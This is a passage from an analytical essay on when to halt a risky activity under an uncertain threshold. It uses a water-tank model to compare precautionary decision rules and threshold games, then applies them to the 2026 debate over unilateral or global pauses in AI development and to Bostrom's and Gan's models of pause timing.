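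Minimax regret also depends on options that the operator would never use. If the supply pipe in the original tank could not raise the water above 80, an operator who stopped at x could miss at most 80 − x. The best level would then fall from 20 to 10, even though the operator was never going to fill the tank to 80.

### When the worst case should decide

Bishop first defended the safe minimum standard with a worst-case argument. Suppose a wild plant contains the cure for a disease that may break out. The worst outcome is an outbreak without the plant, so a planner who guards against the worst case should save the plant if saving it costs less than an outbreak. But in 1991 Ready and Bishop showed that a small change to the example reverses the answer. If the disease is certain to come and the plant may not contain a cure, the worst outcome is to pay for saving a useless plant and suffer the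 disease as well, so the same planner should let the plant die out.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only under certain conditions, most of which come from John Rawls. Decision makers must lack reliable probabilities and care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The other options must carry a risk of outcomes they cannot accept. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which rules out decisions based on imaginary disasters.

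An operator with an empty tank does not meet the second condition, because the cautious option leaves the tank empty, but an operator who has 70 centimetres and needs only 65 does. Gardiner's conditions therefore give more support to stopping an activity that has already met most needs than to never starting one. To apply the condition about realistic outcomes, the operator again faces the problem of deciding which heights are possible.

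Even where the conditions hold, maximin does not identify a particular moment to stop. If the valve closes instantly, the present level is always the highest one that the operator knows to be safe, so under maximin the operator should always stop now. With a slow valve, maximin can give the operator no reason to prefer stopping to continuing. Suppose the water has reached 30 centimetres and another 10 will run in after the order. The seam may be in those 10 centimetres, so the worst outcome of closing the valve now is a burst, just as it is for filling the tank to the top. Under minimax regret, the operator should give the order at 10 centimetres so that the water stops at 20, or at once if the water has already passed 10.

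*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that one core principle captures people's intuitions about precaution. It argues that a few precautionary practices in navigation do this better, and that nobody can rank them by strength. The braking rules for trains and aircraft described earlier fit this view because they are all precautionary but differ in what they assume about the danger and the brake.

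*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes two reasons for focusing on bad outcomes. One is aversion to unknown probabilities, and the other is a tendency to give bad outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are known. The paper argues that the second is the better basis for precaution. If so, better estimates of the threshold would not remove the case for stopping early. For example, an operator might know that every height is equally likely but weight the good outcome by the square of its probability. That operator should stop at 33 instead of 50 if there is no flood damage, and should not start if K = 60.

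### Whether a halt is the cautious choice

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong principle rules out everything. If it forbids any course that might cause serious harm, it forbids both continuing and halting, because halting might also cause serious harm by depriving people of the activity's benefits. If a town is short of water, for instance, an operator who leaves the tank empty may also endanger lives.

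In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner discuss a claim by Graham, a critic of the principle. Graham argued that the United States stopped building nuclear reactors as a precaution after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and became deeply dependent on fossil fuels as a result. Hansen and Tickner reply that cost was the more immediate cause of the halt. By September 1974, years before the accident, utilities had already delayed 57 of 191 planned reactors by a year or more. This weakens Graham's example, but not the general point that a halt can do harm.

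Daniel Steel answered Sunstein in a 2015 book by making the principle more specific. Anyone applying it has to say how serious a harm must be, and how good the evidence for it, before a precaution is required. The precaution must be proportionate to the threat, and the same standard must not count against the precaution. If the evidence of a weak seam is good but a water shortage is only speculation, the operator can halt without inconsistency. If the evidence for both dangers is equally good, the operator should look for a different precaution, such as slowing the flow.

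American regulators found such a precaution in 1978. Nitrites in bacon can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, so banning them would have reduced the risk of cancer but raised the risk of botulism. According to Hansen and Tickner, the Department of Agriculture instead required producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar substance, which blocks the harmful reaction.

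Steel's reply shows how a strong principle can avoid forbidding everything, but it does not give a stopping level. To judge what is proportionate to the threat, the operator still needs a rough idea of how likely the seam is to lie just ahead.

Martin Peterson made a more formal objection in 2006. He considered the rule that, when two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, people should always choose the one less likely to do so. He proved that this rule conflicts with a set of standard requirements for rational choice. One of them is that some reduction in the chance of catastrophe must exactly make up for a loss of ordinary benefits. In the tank, each extra centimetre makes a burst slightly more likely. Under the rule, no amount of water could justify that, so the operator could never start.

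A defender of the principle can reject the requirement about trade-offs, but anyone who wants to fill the tank at all has to accept some trade-off. In 2019, H. Orri Stefánsson proved similar results for two plausible versions of the principle, and concluded that the principle is hard to combine with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. He left open whether people should give up the principle, give up the requirements, or not apply the principle in such cases.

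One way to allow this is to ignore very small chances of catastrophe, say those below 2%. The result then depends on whether the operator applies that limit to each step or to the whole plan. If the tank is equally likely to burst at any height, each further centimetre stays within the limit until the water reaches about 50 centimetres, by which point the tank has had a 50% chance of bursting. If the operator applies the limit to the whole plan, the water has to stop at 2 centimetres. Regulators who approve an activity one step at a time therefore need a limit for the total risk as well as for each step.

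### Unpleasant surprises

The rules so far assume that the operator can at least list what might happen. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, relax this assumption by letting the decision maker give each possibility a "degree of membership" from 0 to 1, instead of either including it in the list or leaving it out. Unlike probabilities, these degrees don't have to add up to 1, so raising one does not force the others down.

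To use minimax regret, the decision maker multiplies the regret in each case by that case's degree of membership. In the taller tank, if heights up to 100 centimetres have full membership and those above have 0.5, the best level with K = 60 is about 27 instead of 70. If the heights above 100 have a membership below about 0.44, the best level is 20, as if the tank were only 100 centimetres high. Dominitz and Manski show that the same weighting does not work for maximin, because when every outcome is positive, multiplying an impossible case's outcome by zero makes it the worst case.

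Second, Dominitz and Manski add a case for everything that nobody has thought of. The decision maker cannot describe this case, but may be able to say roughly how much worse one option would turn out than another. Suppose that filling the tank to 20 is worth 4 centimetres more on average than leaving it empty if the operator has listed all the dangers, but 30 to 200 centimetres less if there is an unlisted danger, such as something in the water that attacks the steel. If the listed cases have a total weight of 1, the operator should fill the tank when the unlisted case has a weight below 0.02, and leave it empty when the weight is above 0.13. Between those weights, either option could be better.

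This clearly justifies precaution when surprises are mostly unpleasant and mostly affect one option. Dominitz and Manski take this argument from Grant and Quiggin and apply it to earlier studies that used minimax regret to choose a climate policy based on six climate models. If the truth may be worse than all six models predict, those studies were too optimistic, and cutting emissions quickly may be the safer option.

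The argument is weaker if stopping can also bring bad surprises. If the operator cannot rule out that an empty tank would turn out worse, the average no longer gives a definite reason to leave it empty, however much weight the surprise is given. It is also unclear whether people can put useful numbers on something they can't describe. Dominitz and Manski plan to study whether real decision makers find the method helpful.

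### A cap on later decision makers

A fixed rule may also help when the people in charge keep changing. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, model a series of planners, each briefly in charge of a useful activity that adds to a stock that never falls. The tipping point either was passed at the start or lies at a known higher level, and nobody knows which. Once the stock has passed it, a catastrophe may come at any time and end all benefits.

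As with the tank that cracks silently, a single planner who stayed in charge would become more confident with every quiet year that the tipping point had not been passed. The short-term planners see the size of the stock but ignore the evidence from those years. Suppose they all take office believing there is a 40% chance that the tipping point has been passed, when 30% would have been right at the start. They still believe this after ten quiet years.

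The early planners' pessimism makes them less careful, because someone who believes that the tipping point has already been passed sees little reason to hold back. They therefore do too much, and a cap on early activity leaves society better off. Guillouet and Martimort prove this for a higher tipping point that is either close enough or far enough away. If the planners are too optimistic instead, they may hold back too much, and a minimum level of activity could help.

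Whoever writes the rule has to know in which direction later planners will be wrong. Guillouet and Martimort suggest that blunt caps are less necessary where institutions, such as independent agencies with long horizons, preserve what earlier planners learned. Their earlier paper, *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, defines the precautionary principle as a cap that nobody can adjust for a fixed period, which resembles a halt with a fixed end date.

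In the model in *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2024), a different lack of information makes planners too cautious. They see the stock but cannot tell whether an earlier planner departed from the expected course. Each assumes that the others were careful and infers that the tipping point is probably still ahead, so caution seems worthwhile. The planners therefore do less than would be best, and a cap would hold them back further. Simulations suggest that their excess caution does society little harm.

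### How often precaution proves needless

Critics of the precautionary principle expect it to produce many needless rules. For a review published by the European Environment Agency in 2013, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged false alarms. They accepted a case only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more on the scale they used) that the suspected danger was not real.

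| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 |
| No regulation followed | 11 |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, and that fear of them is misplaced. Their review shows that many popular examples of needless precaution are poor ones, but not how often precaution is needless.

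The 88 cases are accusations, mostly from a few books, and not a sample of precautionary rules. They leave out needless rules that nobody wrote about and most of the rules that turned out to be justified. The number of false alarms also depends heavily on the 32 undecided cases. If all of them proved harmless and governments had regulated them, it would rise from 4 to 36. A rule can also be too strict even when the risk is real. Hansen and Tickner count acid rain as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive forests, but that does not settle how much anyone should have spent on preventing it.

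They acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently. They also suggest that false alarms may be rare because regulators try hard to avoid them, and so miss more real dangers. If so, we can't infer much from the low count about what would happen if governments became more cautious.

The four false alarms are also weak evidence about halts, because the US government responded to two of them by doing more of something. In 1971 it had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a crop disease to return in force. In 1976 it set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials suspended the programme over a possible link to a rare nerve disease. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, which would have kept the choice open,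 but the advisory committee never really discussed the idea. The third false alarm led to a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, which people could still buy.

Only the fourth case, food irradiation, resembles a halt. In 1968 American regulators withdrew their approval for irradiated canned bacon after worrying results in animals. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that food irradiated at moderate doses was safe, and regulators allowed irradiated spices in 1983. Researchers were able to show that the alarm was false because they could keep feeding irradiated food to animals while its sale was restricted. If an activity can be tested only by carrying it out in full, people who halt it needlessly may never get the evidence that would place the case on a list of false alarms.

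## When several actors approach the same threshold

In the tank examples so far, one operator has controlled the only valve. Now suppose several operators fill the same tank, each through a separate tap that closes instantly. Each owns the water they let in, and all of them lose their water if the seam splits.

If everyone knows that the seam is at 80 centimetres, two operators can let in 40 each and stop. Game theorists call this an equilibrium because neither operator can do better by changing plans alone. Another centimetre would split the seam and destroy the 40 that each already has. There are also worse equilibria, because an operator who is sure that the other will overfill the tank gains nothing by holding back. But if each trusts the other to stop at 40, neither has to be forced to stop.

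Now suppose the seam could be at any height from 0 to 100. If a flood does no damage (K = 0), an operator who owned all the water would stop at 50. When two operators have let in 25 each, the next centimetre has a 1 in 50 chance of splitting the seam. Whoever adds it gains a centimetre and risks only their own 25, an expected loss of half a centimetre. The other operator faces the same expected loss, but the one adding water has no reason to count it, so both go on past 50.

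Each operator stops when the gain from the next step no longer exceeds the hazard rate times their own loss. If n operators let in equal amounts and share the flood damage K equally, the water stops at

(100n − K) / (n + 1)

| Operators | Final level, K = 0 | Average value to all, K = 0 | Final level, K = 60 | Average value to all, K = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 20 | 4 |
| 2 | 67 | 22 | 47 | −3 |
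| 5 | 83 | 14 | 73 | −24 |
| 10 | 91 | 8 | 85 | −39 |

With K = 60, even two operators do worse on average than if they had left the tank empty. Neither can fix this alone, because an operator who closes their own tap still bears the loss from a flood the other causes.

One operator's restraint protects the tank less when there are more operators. With K = 0, if one of two operators never opens their tap, the other stops at 50 instead of the 67 they would have reached together. If one of ten never opens theirs, the water reaches 90 instead of 91.

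A better estimate of the seam's height can make it worthwhile again for operators to hold back. Suppose the seam lies between 70 and 90, so that the first centimetre above 70 has a 1 in 20 chance of splitting it. Two operators with 35 centimetres each would face an expected loss of 1.75 centimetres for a gain of 1, so both stop at 70. Five operators with 14 each would face an expected loss of only 0.7, so they go on to 75, where the tank has a 25% chance of bursting. The operators stay at the bottom of the range only if the range is no wider than the amount each would lose if the tank burst.

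### Experiments with a shared threshold

In 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested a similar game with real money as a model of climate negotiations. They put players in groups of ten and gave each player ten chips worth 10 cents each, ten chips worth €1 each and a separate €20. Players could keep their chips or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid 5 cents to each player. If the group contributed fewer than 150 of its 200 chips, each player lost €15.

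The danger here comes from contributing too little, so each chip a player keeps brings the group closer to it. An equal share of the 150 chips is 15, which cost a player €6. In return, each player gets €7.50 from the group's contributions and avoids losing €15. If the group would otherwise contribute exactly 150, a player who holds back one €1 chip saves 95 cents but loses €15.

In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Keeping a chip then raised the chance of the catastrophe by only one percentage point, which cost the player an expected 15 cents. The player also lost the 5 cents they would have earned by contributing the chip, but still came out 80 cents ahead. Each €1 chip that someone kept cost the group as a whole €2, so the group would have done best by contributing everything.

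Players could propose a target and make non-binding pledges before they contributed. When the threshold was known, most groups avoided the catastrophe. Making the size of the loss uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, made little difference. But when the threshold's location was uncertain, cooperation collapsed, and players contributed much less than they had pledged.

In 2014, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the width of the range in which the threshold could lie. Once a group has contributed enough to be completely safe, a player who holds back a €1 chip saves 95 cents but adds an expected loss of €15 divided by the width of the range in chips. Holding back is therefore profitable only if the range is wider than about 16 chips. Full cooperation is an equilibrium when the range is 145 to 155, but not when it is 140 to 160.

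The players behaved much as this calculation predicts. Groups often avoided the catastrophe when the range was narrower than the dividing line, and almost always failed when it was wider. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 still leaves each player better off holding back. Almost any better estimate of the threshold is useful to a single operator, but in a group without binding agreements, research may do little for cooperation until it makes the estimate very precise.

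The experiments probably make cooperation harder than it has to be, because players could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. Governments can trade concessions, impose penalties and meet again the following year. On the other hand, the players had equal resources and knew all the odds, and governments have neither advantage.

### When the danger helps people hold back

Florian Diekert found a more hopeful result in a 2017 model. In it, several users share a resource that renews itself fully but collapses for good if their total use exceeds an unknown threshold. Trying a higher level of use shows only whether that level was too high. If the present level is known to be safe and valuable enough, the users can all stay there without an agreement, as a single owner would. The less valuable the safe level is, the more the users experiment. If it is worth very little, the only equilibrium is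 to use up the resource at once.

The tank shows why the value of the safe level matters. Suppose the previous shift has left 70 centimetres of water and the seam could be anywhere between 70 and 100. Two operators who own 35 centimetres each would risk losing about 1.2 centimetres on average to gain 1, so neither opens a tap. Ten operators who own 7 centimetres each would risk losing less than a quarter of a centimetre for the same gain, so they go on.

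This does not conflict with Barrett and Dannenberg's results. With the widest range in their experiment, each chip a player kept added so little risk that the possible loss of €15 did not deter them. In Diekert's cautious equilibrium, each user has enough to lose from the next step to be deterred from taking it.

In both models, crossing the threshold harms everyone. In 2020, Chen studied a game in which several players approach a common threshold but only the one who crosses it bears the loss. A rule that whoever splits the seam must compensate all the others can create a similar situation in the tank. Each operator then risks the value of the whole tank with every extra centimetre, and with K = 0 they all stop at 50. Where one actor's safe step shows the others that they can take it too, each also has a reason to let someone else go first. But compensation deters people only from harm they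 could pay for, and a company cannot compensate anyone for a catastrophe that destroys it along with everyone else.

### Saving a lead for a late pause

An operator who closes their tap keeps the water they have as long as the seam holds, but a company that stops developing AI may lose customers and influence to rivals that carry on. In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, called for a way to slow or pause development if AI systems start improving themselves faster than society can manage the risks. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026), the company also warned that a unilateral slowdown could backfire if less cautious developers kept going.

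That autumn, people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI argued over whether companies should stop anyway. In *Against SURA*, the writer Scott Alexander (2026) opposed the position he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defines its supporters as people who believe that safety-minded companies and countries must stop even if they expect others to keep racing, and that safety-minded employees should quit, but who have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

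Alexander's first choice is a global pause, preferably lasting decades. If that fails, he thinks the safety-minded companies should keep as large a joint lead as they can over everyone else. Shortly before AI becomes superintelligent (far more capable than people), they should pause together and use the lead for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They should then release their AI just before their competitors catch up. Alexander calls this plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if there is no global pause.

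A lead is the time rivals need to reach the leader's present level. It limits how long a halt can be useful, because once rivals have passed the leader, they decide when the highest level rises further. A company with a six-month lead therefore has to decide when to use those six months for a halt.

The case for saving months of lead for a later pause is that researchers could then work with AI close to the kind they need to make safe, and use it to help with their research. Suppose these advantages double the value of a month's research every four months. A six-month pause now would then achieve only a quarter as much as the same pause eight months later. A company that paused now and lost its lead would have no lead left to use when research was most valuable.

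But the rapid progress that makes late research valuable also makes the right moment to stop easy to miss. If the level doubles every four months, a company that needs one month to recognise the danger and another to stop will end up 41% above the level at which the first sign appeared. To be safer, it could stop four months before its best estimate of when it will reach the threshold. The pause could still last six months, but the company's AI would be half as capable during it, and by the same assumption the research would be worth half as much.

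The company also has to judge when its rivals will arrive. If it overestimates its lead by a month, a rival overtakes it before it has released anything, and if it underestimates by a month, it gives up the last month of research. A late pause therefore depends on two uncertain dates, the date the company would reach the danger point and the date its nearest rival would arrive.

### How long the lead would last

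Alexander's examples are leads of six months and two months. The pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks that Anthropic is in effect following a plan of this kind and expects it to have a lead of less than a month to use. That would leave little time to find a problem, fix it and test the result. CA23 does see points in the plan's favour, for example that it is one of very few that anyone has worked out in full.

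The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that even a much longer lead would be too short. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, its researcher Eli Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. If alignment takes years, a late pause fails even if the company times it perfectly. This disagreement is about how much research is needed, not where the threshold lies.

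Rivals may slow down when the leader does, because some of them train their models on the leader's outputs (distillation) or steal its methods. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect a US slowdown to slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. If rivals lost a third of their speed this way, a six-month lead would last nine months. For the same reason, a company that speeds up to build a lead may gain less than it expects.

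### Which disagreements are about the threshold

Some of those who oppose a unilateral pause simply think that the danger is further away. The blogger Nicholas Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. In Decker's view, AI companies can reduce the risk through costly precautions, such as closer monitoring or delays when a situation looks risky, but they need a lead to afford them. If they paused now, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says that it had no influence on the views in it.)

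If Decker is right about the three years, a company with a lead of a few months would use up that lead long before it mattered. If the threshold could be much closer, a company that planned to wait until the last moment could cross it by accident. Someone who is unsure which is true still has to weigh the next step against the hazard rate, and rivals may take that step instead.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks stopping too little is so much worse than stopping too much that people should worry much less about the latter. Grace, who favours stopping dangerous AI soon, also thinks there is little risk that a halted technology would stay halted for an extremely long time, because people would remember what they were missing. The long bans on nuclear power give some reason to doubt this. A company that pauses alone can resume whenever it likes, but resuming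 does not restore the lead it has lost. Grace's comparison therefore supports a halt by everyone more clearly than a halt by a single company.

### Which disagreements are about the brake

Several companies can begin a joint pause only after they agree on it. If they start negotiating when the danger is already close, the time spent negotiating adds to the lag, and the level keeps rising. Stopping may also be hardest at that point, because the AI would be worth more than ever and the managers who had to order the halt would be under great pressure to believe they could safely go a little further.

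A company can act faster if it pauses alone. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, points out that the company can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is less disruptive than using a definition every company has to accept. It might stop only its largest training runs, or also its smaller experiments on making AI more capable. It could then work with other companies and governments to make the definition stricter and more compatible with theirs, so the first pause would partly be a test of how to pause.

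If the companies plan to pause late, they could reduce the lag by agreeing beforehand on what would have to stop, what would trigger the halt and how they would check on each other. Most of that preparation would also help with a global pause. Alexander mentions that technology for verifying a treaty helps with the global pause, the first choice, but the companies' fallback also needs some way of checking, unless one company holds the whole lead.

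### Which disagreements are about rivals

Irving thinks Alexander attacks a weak version of the unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company stops training more capable models and avoids layoffs by moving staff to alignment and product improvement. If the pause does not lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

Whether such a trial is worthwhile depends mainly on how likely others are to follow. Suppose that a month of research is worth 1 now and 4 near the danger point. A company that saves a six-month lead for a late pause gets 24. If it first pauses for two months and nobody follows, it gets 2 from those months and 16 from the remaining four, for a total of 18. If others do follow, a joint pause of two years adds another 24. The trial gives up 6 for a chance to gain 24, so it is worthwhile if the chance that others follow is above 1 in 4.

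That calculation assumes that the late pause works. If it has only an even chance of coming in time, each late month counts for half as much on average. The loss from the trial then falls from 6 to 2, and a 1 in 12 chance that others follow is enough. A company with less than a month of lead cannot run a two-month trial without falling behind, but it also loses little by giving up its late pause. These figures cover only research and leave out the lost sales during the trial and the harm if the late pause comes after the threshold.

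A company could also promise to pause only if its rivals do, but Irving disputes that this is strictly easier than pausing first. To keep such a promise, a company has to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, which companies rarely do. A company that pauses first can watch what the others do, though it still has to decide how long to wait for them.

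Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees with Alexander that a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, and that extreme forms of unilateral stopping could weaken the fallback. Mowshowitz still expects reasonable forms to help on balance, even without a global pause, but admits the effect is uncertain. Mowshowitz argues that employees who quit and explain why can raise public concern, and that faster progress at the safety-minded companies uses up time that everyone needs. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), also by Mowshowitz, adds that Anthropic's own race towards superintelligence leads others to race.

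If rivals do respond to the leader in this way, one drawback of building a lead is that everyone behind speeds up too. In the simple tank game, the response is the opposite. When one operator takes less, the others take more, using part of the room it leaves. With two operators and K = 0, one who stops at 25 instead of 33 lowers the final level by only about 4 centimetres. AI companies may well do both, copying a leader that races and moving into the markets of one that stops. None of the participants has measured which effect is larger, and much of the dispute depends on it.

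The AI Futures Project's plan applies a conditional pause to a country. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development should resume only if negotiations fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race. The United States should then proceed as slowly as it can without losing to China, while also trying to slow China down. Alexander says unilateral stopping lacks a plan for what happens if the race continues. This proposal includes one, but it still gives up some of the US lead before anyone knows whether China will agree.

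### Whether to race because others will

In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the late pause on different grounds. He says that until the last step it is the same as an open race, since the supposedly responsible companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can to get there first. The plan makes sense to a developer who believes it is the responsible one, but every developer can believe that. Buterin therefore asks whether the world would be better if everyone acted the same way, a test inspired by Alexander's earlier essays.

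The late pause fails this test if several rivals each consider themselves the most trustworthy, because all of them would speed up and none would have much of a lead left to use for a pause. This resembles the shared tank, where each operator's reason for continuing also applies to all the others. But the test does not settle what a company should do when it expects the others to continue regardless. In the tank with an unknown seam, an agreement to stop at 50 needs enforcement, because each operator would gain by breaking it.

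Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander's reply. Alexander repeats that the first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments and the second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies, and accepts that those companies may fail to agree. But Alexander does not think that failing to reach a bargain means the better side should surrender. Alexander argues that a country can want to abolish nuclear weapons without giving up its own while its enemies keep theirs, and that people who hate war need not ask Ukraine to stop defending itself.

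Pace answers with other comparisons. Suppose that drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. A government that found out would have reason to stop both. In another of Pace's examples, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would cause human extinction, whoever fired them.

The two sets of comparisons assume different things about the danger and about who can act. Disarmament is a good comparison if the main danger is that a rival will have powerful AI and others will not. It is a poor one if any developer that crosses the threshold may destroy everyone, including itself, because building the AI first gives no protection unless the builder also knows how to make it safe. The Mexican government can stop both groups, but a single AI company cannot stop its competitors. If governments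 could and would stop all the companies, Alexander would prefer that too.

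## Timing a pause in AI development

Even if governments could make every AI company pause at the same time, so that none had to fear being overtaken, they would still have to decide when to do it. Two 2026 models of this decision give different answers, mainly because AI becomes dangerous at a different point in each.

### When delay costs lives

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, so some of the people who died during a pause might otherwise have been saved.

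In the simplest version of the model, the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people now alive have 40 more years to live on average. After a successful launch, the death rate would fall to that of healthy 20-year-olds, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. A failed launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of failure is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than a certain 40 years. If success added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

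A second version lets the risk fall as researchers make AI safer. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after it. If the launch comes after t years, people now alive can expect to live for another

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁

years. The first term counts the years before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. P(t) is the risk of failure, which shrinks at a steady rate r, so that P(t) = P(0) × e^(−rt).

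This leads to a stopping rule much like the one for the tank. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

r × P > m₀ × (1 − P) − m₁

The left side is how fast the risk is falling. The right side, apart from the tiny m₁, is the yearly chance of dying and so missing a launch that would have succeeded. The two are equal when P = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r). The table shows the resulting waits.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% |
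|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | 9 years | 18 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate speed. Waiting achieves too little if the risk falls very slowly, and a few years are enough if it falls very quickly.

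The rule permits a great deal of risk. If the chance that launching kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, the best plan is to launch after about nine years, when the chance is still 32%. Life expectancy is then about 774 years. Waiting for the risk to fall to 5% would take 45 years. Two thirds of the people now alive would have died by then, and life expectancy would be only about 460 years.

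Replacing the figure of 1,400 years with endless life would shorten the best wait in this example only from about 9 years to 8. But if success raised life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the best wait would be about 30 years. Discounting future years by 3% a year lengthens the original wait from 9 years to 15. If, with that discounting, life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to about 6 years.

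People of different ages should also prefer different launch dates. In the same example, someone who expects to live another 10 years should want an immediate launch, while someone who expects to live another 70 should want to wait about 17 years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to wait.

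### A late pause after fast progress

Like Alexander, Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive late in development, so he divides the time before launch into two phases. The first lasts until AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) is ready to deploy, and the second is a deliberate pause before deployment. He expects very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months of the pause, fast progress for about another year, and then slower progress as researchers run out of easier problems.

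Suppose the risk is 20% when AGI becomes available, then falls at a rate of 90% a year for four months, 50% a year for the next year, and 5% a year after that. By the rule above, the company should pause for 16 months and launch when the risk is a little under 5%. If the risk fell by only 5% a year from the start, the company should launch at once. The pause is worthwhile because research lowers the risk quickly at first, and it ends when that progress slows.

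In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years. If the decision maker can also speed up the first phase, it is often best to do so to reach the productive stage sooner. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Another version adds safety tests. The risk starts out equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so it averages 50%. Each time research has cut the risk by another fifth, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen to 40%. A pass lowers it to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. A system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five, so one pass is weak evidence of safety, but several in a row justify an earlier launch. The decision maker therefore does better with a rule for responding to results than with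 a fixed date.

### What the model leaves out

Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives would replace the yearly death rate of 2.5% in the same calculation with the yearly probability that other dangers end humanity. If that probability is 0.1%, and the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best wait is about 64 years instead of 9. Most people probably care about both the living and humanity's survival, but even a modest concern for future generations can lengthen the best wait considerably.

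The model also treats a 32% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 32% of people. Many would consider extinction worse, because it leaves no survivors to have descendants. Few would agree to kill a third of humanity so that the rest could live for centuries. A defender can reply that the model only calculates life expectancy and is not meant to show that any particular risk is morally acceptable.

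Bostrom accepts that a longer wait would also be justified if medicine could extend lives without superintelligence. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch 50 years from now. But Bostrom does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. The model also leaves out failures worse than death, such as a few people using AI to enslave everyone else.

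In *full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work.

### Keeping the risk under a ceiling

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan considers a regulator who makes two promises. The first is a ceiling on the risk, in any month, that people will permanently lose control of AI. The second is a deadline that limits how many months any level of capability may be delayed, so that a rival cannot take the lead. The regulator must make both promises without knowing how much safety research reduces the risk.

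In the model,

monthly hazard = (danger of running the current AI + danger per step up × speed) × e^(−S)

where S measures safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard. A pause removes the danger of stepping up to a stronger AI, but the danger of running the current one continues.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at virtually all mental tasks. The chance of catastrophe over that period is 75%, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The ceiling on the hazard is 0.049 a month, or about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. The deadline allows a delay of 12 months. At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling after 13.1 months and reaches 1.20 a month by the end of the period,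 when a catastrophe within the next month would be about 70% likely.

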